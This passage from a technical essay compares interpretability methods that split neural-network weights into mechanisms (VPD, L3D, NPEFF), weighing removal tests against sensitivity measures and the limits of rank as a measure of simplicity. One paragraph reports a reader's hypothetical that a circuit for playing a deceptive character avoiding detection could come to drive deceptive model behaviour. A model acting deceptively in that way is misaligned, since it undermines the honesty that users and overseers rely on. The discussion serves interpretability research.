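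This was an easy test for joint use because the inputs in toy networks of this kind are active independently, so pieces of the same function appear together, usually without pieces of other functions. Mayner also built 27 artificial decompositions in which joint use carried no information about the correct groups. On these, the Fisher measure scored 0.36 and joint use scored 0. The Fisher measure also tends to merge pieces that respond to unrelated inputs but have the same effect on the output, while joint use keeps them apart.

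For the four-layer language model, which has no known answer, Mayner divided the subcomponents into 1,024 groups and measured how well a limited number of groups preserved the model's predictions. Joint use again did best. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the groups selected under joint use restored nearly all of the model's preference for "her", while those selected under the two main gradient-based alternatives restored almost none.

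However, removing the groups based on joint use also did much more damage to predictions on unrelated text, so their greater effect may not be entirely specific to the behaviours tested. The experiment judged groups by removing them, and joint use is based on importances that VPD also trained using removals. The result therefore supports joint use as the better way to finish a decomposition based on removal, but it can't show that removal is the right basis for defining mechanisms.

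### Dependence on layers and matrices

Description length also depends on how the weights are divided into matrices. With the settings used earlier (1,024 components and *α* = 8), a rank-one mechanism in a single matrix takes 18 bits, while one with a rank-one part in each of three matrices takes 34.

The difference affects which components merge. For mechanisms confined to one matrix each, the threshold for merging was 44 percent joint use. For two mechanisms that each span three matrices, it is 71 percent, because every unnecessary use of the merged component adds 24 bits instead of 8. The same *α* therefore divides mechanisms more finely when they span several layers.

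Sometimes the division into matrices reflects only how engineers store the weights. An attention head applies its value matrix and its output matrix with nothing nonlinear in between, so replacing the pair with their product would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. A pathway that needs two subcomponents when the matrices are separate would then need only one.

In VPD's decomposition, one query subcomponent directs several attention heads to the previous token. If VPD treated each head's query weights as a separate matrix, the same behaviour would need up to six subcomponents. The number of parts therefore depends on how the weights are divided into matrices as well as on the network's behaviour.

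### The missing measure of simplicity

Rank has a deeper problem, because it limits how many directions a piece reads and writes but not what the neurons do with the result. For example, suppose one piece reads a number *x* from the input and sends it to three ReLU neurons with biases of 0, −1 and −2. A second piece combines the neurons' outputs with weights of 1, −2 and 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

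The result rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, falls back to 0 at *x* = 2 and stays there, so the network detects values near 1. If the second piece used only the first neuron, the result would be ReLU(*x*). Both versions consist of two rank-one pieces, so they have the same description length. With the 3,072 neurons of an MLP in the four-layer model, two rank-one pieces could produce a curve with thousands of bends.

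VPD's frequency penalty doesn't capture this difference either, because it depends only on how often the network needs a subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues describe rank and frequency as proxies and warn that rank may fail to reflect complexity in ways they haven't yet identified.

This makes it hard to say which of two faithful decompositions is simpler. Researchers can compare ranks and counts, but the decomposition with fewer components may contain more complicated computations. The choice also depends on how much error one accepts, as the dispute over the output matrix showed.

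### Sensitivity instead of removal

Other methods look for mechanisms by searching parameter space for directions in which a small change to the weights strongly affects the network's output on some inputs but barely affects it on others. They do this without removing anything.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, proposed one such method, L3D. For each input *x*, it takes the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference, *y*<sub>r</sub>. It then calculates how the difference *D* between the two outputs would change with each weight. L3D learns a set of directions *v*<sub>c</sub> such that a small selection *S* of them can approximately reconstruct each of these gradients:

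$$\nabla_\theta D\big(f(x\,|\,\theta),y_r\big)\approx\sum_{c\in S}a_c\,v_c$$

The coefficients *a*<sub>c</sub> vary with the input and the reference. The directions have low rank, like VPD's pieces, but they don't have to sum to the trained weights.

On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, L3D found one direction per feature, as APD and SPD did, though its reconstructed gradients had an error of 19 percent. In a harder model, ten inputs passed through five hidden dimensions, and each output was a different weighted sum of the inputs. L3D again found one direction per input, and the weights recovered from these directions explained 92 percent of the variance in the true weights.

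Another toy model had 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in each group were always present or absent together. Chrisman and colleagues expected each mechanism to have rank five, but rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients nearly as well. The gradients therefore identified the groups much more clearly than they identified the rank of each mechanism.

In one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories, most of the 100 directions seemed interpretable. One was most relevant after "Thank", where the model predicts "you", and another after "Once upon". The reconstruction error was 40 percent, and Chrisman and colleagues used little compute or tuning, so the result is only a first indication that the method works outside toy models.

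Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, developed a related method, NPEFF, and later extended the paper with newer models. NPEFF uses a matrix of Fisher information for each example:

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(y|x)^\top\big]$$

The average is over the model's own predictions *y*. If the weights change by a small vector *δ*, the predictions on *x* change by a KL divergence of about ½*δ*ᵀ*F*(*x*)*δ*. NPEFF then approximates the matrix for each example as a sum of shared parts, each of which may only be added and never subtracted:

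$$F(x)\approx\sum_c w_c(x)\,h_ch_c^\top,\qquad w_c(x)\ge 0$$

Each *h*<sub>c</sub> is a direction in parameter space, and *w*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) measures its role on the example. Unlike a single gradient, the matrix covers all of the model's possible predictions. For a model with 360 million parameters, it would have about 10¹⁷ entries, so Matena and Raffel compressed the gradients to at most about 16,000 numbers per row and then reconstructed the directions in the original parameter space.

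NPEFF was applied to a 360-million-parameter language model on four classification and question-answering tasks. Human raters saw a common theme in 78 percent of the components tested on one task and 90 percent on another, compared with 3 and 1 percent for random groups of examples. One component responded to questions about losing weight quickly. Shifting the weights along a component's direction changed predictions on its leading examples about 12 to 45 times as much as on random examples, depending on the task.

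These methods can disagree with removal even about very small networks. The following cases are illustrative calculations.

| Network | What removal finds | What local sensitivity finds |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, *a* + *b*), with *a* = *b* = 1 | At least one of the two mechanisms must stay | Neither mechanism |
| 3*x*₁ + 0*x*₂ | A component for *x*₁ only | A direction for each input |
| *w*₁*w*₂*x*, with weights (2, 3) | The vector (2, 3) | The direction (3, 2) |
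| 1 + *a* − *b*, with *a* = *b* = 1 | Both mechanisms must stay | One direction that raises *a* and lowers *b* |

In the second row, the network ignores *x*₂, so there is nothing to remove. But increasing the zero weight would change the output whenever *x*₂ is present, so a sensitivity method includes it. The third row is the toy network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. A small change to the first weight affects the output more than the same change to the second, because the network multiplies the first result by 3. With weights of 1 and 10, the two vectors would be almost 80 degrees apart.

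Removal tests identify which parts of the network are necessary for its current output, while sensitivity measurements identify which small changes would alter that output. Someone who wants to explain a prediction needs removal tests, but someone planning to fine-tune the model may learn more from sensitivity. Matena and Raffel acknowledge that their interventions don't prove that the model implements a particular algorithm. Chrisman and colleagues worry that some mechanisms may respond quite differently to large changes than to small ones, which is less of a problem for methods that test removals.

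Neither approach yields a unique list of parts so far. NPEFF's directions were fairly consistent between seeds, with average similarities from 0.85 to 0.93 on the two tasks Matena and Raffel checked. These figures aren't directly comparable with VPD's, because they come from much smaller decompositions whose components were matched one to one. However, NPEFF's components split into more specific ones as the number available grew, and Matena and Raffel recommend choosing the number according to the detail one wants. In VPD, by contrast, the number of subcomponents in use is stable, but their contents vary between runs.

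### Circuits in near-constant use

A more basic objection is that transformers may not divide into rarely used parts. A reader of the VPD announcement in 2026 suggested that the method relies on each component affecting only a small share of tokens, while the most important circuits may be useful on many. The reader's example was a circuit for playing a deceptive character who is trying not to get caught. This circuit might matter on one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary training text, but much more often after further training if it had come to drive deceptive behaviour. The reader doubted that transformers are very sparse, but thought a small one might still have a satisfying sparse explanation because the world it models probably has one.

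One of VPD's developers replied that the method can find components that are used almost constantly, such as the pair that directs attention to the previous token. The method would have trouble with circuits used at every position, but this should ease if the circuits are sometimes inactive, because separating them then lowers the training loss. It was uncertain whether the optimisation could do this in practice for very common circuits.

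This incentive fades as circuits are used more often. Suppose one matrix contains two rank-one circuits, each used independently at a share *p* of positions. The correct split needs an average of 2*p* pieces per position. A false split that mixes the circuits needs both pieces whenever either circuit is in use, which multiplies the average by 2 − *p*.

| Share of positions that use each circuit | Pieces needed, correct split | Pieces needed, mixed split | Increase |
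|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 99% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 10% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |

At 100 percent the two splits are equally good, so the penalty does not favour the true circuits. At 99 percent the true circuits have a small advantage, but other training errors could easily obscure it. Grouping is a separate problem. Two unrelated circuits that are each used most of the time will often be active together, so they may end up in one component.

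The four-layer model needs only about 2 percent of its active subcomponents at an average position. This is weak evidence against the objection, because VPD's penalties favor short lists of subcomponents, and running only the listed ones makes the model's predictions noticeably worse. Some of what the lists leave out could be computation spread thinly over many parts. Chrisman and colleagues raise the related question, about their own method, of whether a decomposition should include a circuit that serves as "scaffolding" for every output.

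### From a list of parts to a computation

Even a unique list of parts wouldn't explain how the network computes its output. For predictions such as a possessive pronoun or a closing bracket, Bushnaq and colleagues connected VPD's subcomponents in attribution graphs, which show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input. But these graphs don't contain the functions that turn one activation into the next, so they can't reproduce the output without the original model.

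For example, suppose two subcomponents each send 1 to a neuron. One version of the neuron computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) and another computes ReLU(*a* + *b*). In both versions, a small change in either input changes the output by the same amount, so a gradient-based graph is the same for both, with each connection given a strength of 1. If we remove *b*, however, the first output falls to 0 and the second only to 1. The first neuron needs both inputs at full strength to output 1, while the second adds them. Describing this difference requires a computational graph, which specifies how each value follows from the earlier ones.

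Bushnaq and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy for the matrices that read directly from the residual stream, because the activations of their subcomponents are weighted sums of earlier ones, apart from a normalisation step. The matrices that follow the MLP neurons and the attention heads are more difficult. A single subcomponent in an MLP's output matrix may depend on thousands of neurons, each of which could respond to any combination of subcomponents in the input matrix.

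Most of these combinations may not matter. If the same MLP looks up the Eiffel Tower's location and does arithmetic with months, any interaction between the two circuits could cause errors, so training should discourage it. Another reason is that many strongly interacting subcomponents would be difficult to remove in arbitrary combinations.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated a rough interaction score for every pair of subcomponents in an MLP's input matrix. The score is high if the two write to the same neurons and are often important, with large activations, at the same positions. It is scaled so that the first subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1. If two subcomponents write to the same neurons at the same positions, but one does so ten times as strongly, the score is 10 when the weaker one comes first and 0.1 when the stronger one does.

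In the first layer, most scores were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents in the same group, and many others involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. This gives some support for studying the groups separately, but the result is partly due to how the groups and scores are defined. Both depend on subcomponents being used together, so members of a group tend to score highly even if their interaction has no important effect. The score also doesn't measure whether an interaction changes the model's output.

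Strong interactions were especially common in the second layer. Bushnaq and colleagues think this may be a sign that VPD's decomposition of that layer is "somewhat pathological". A better version of the score could help researchers choose between decompositions that pass the removal tests equally well. If one seed produced parts with few important interactions and another produced parts with many, the first would be more useful for explaining the computation, even if both had the same rank and number of active parts.
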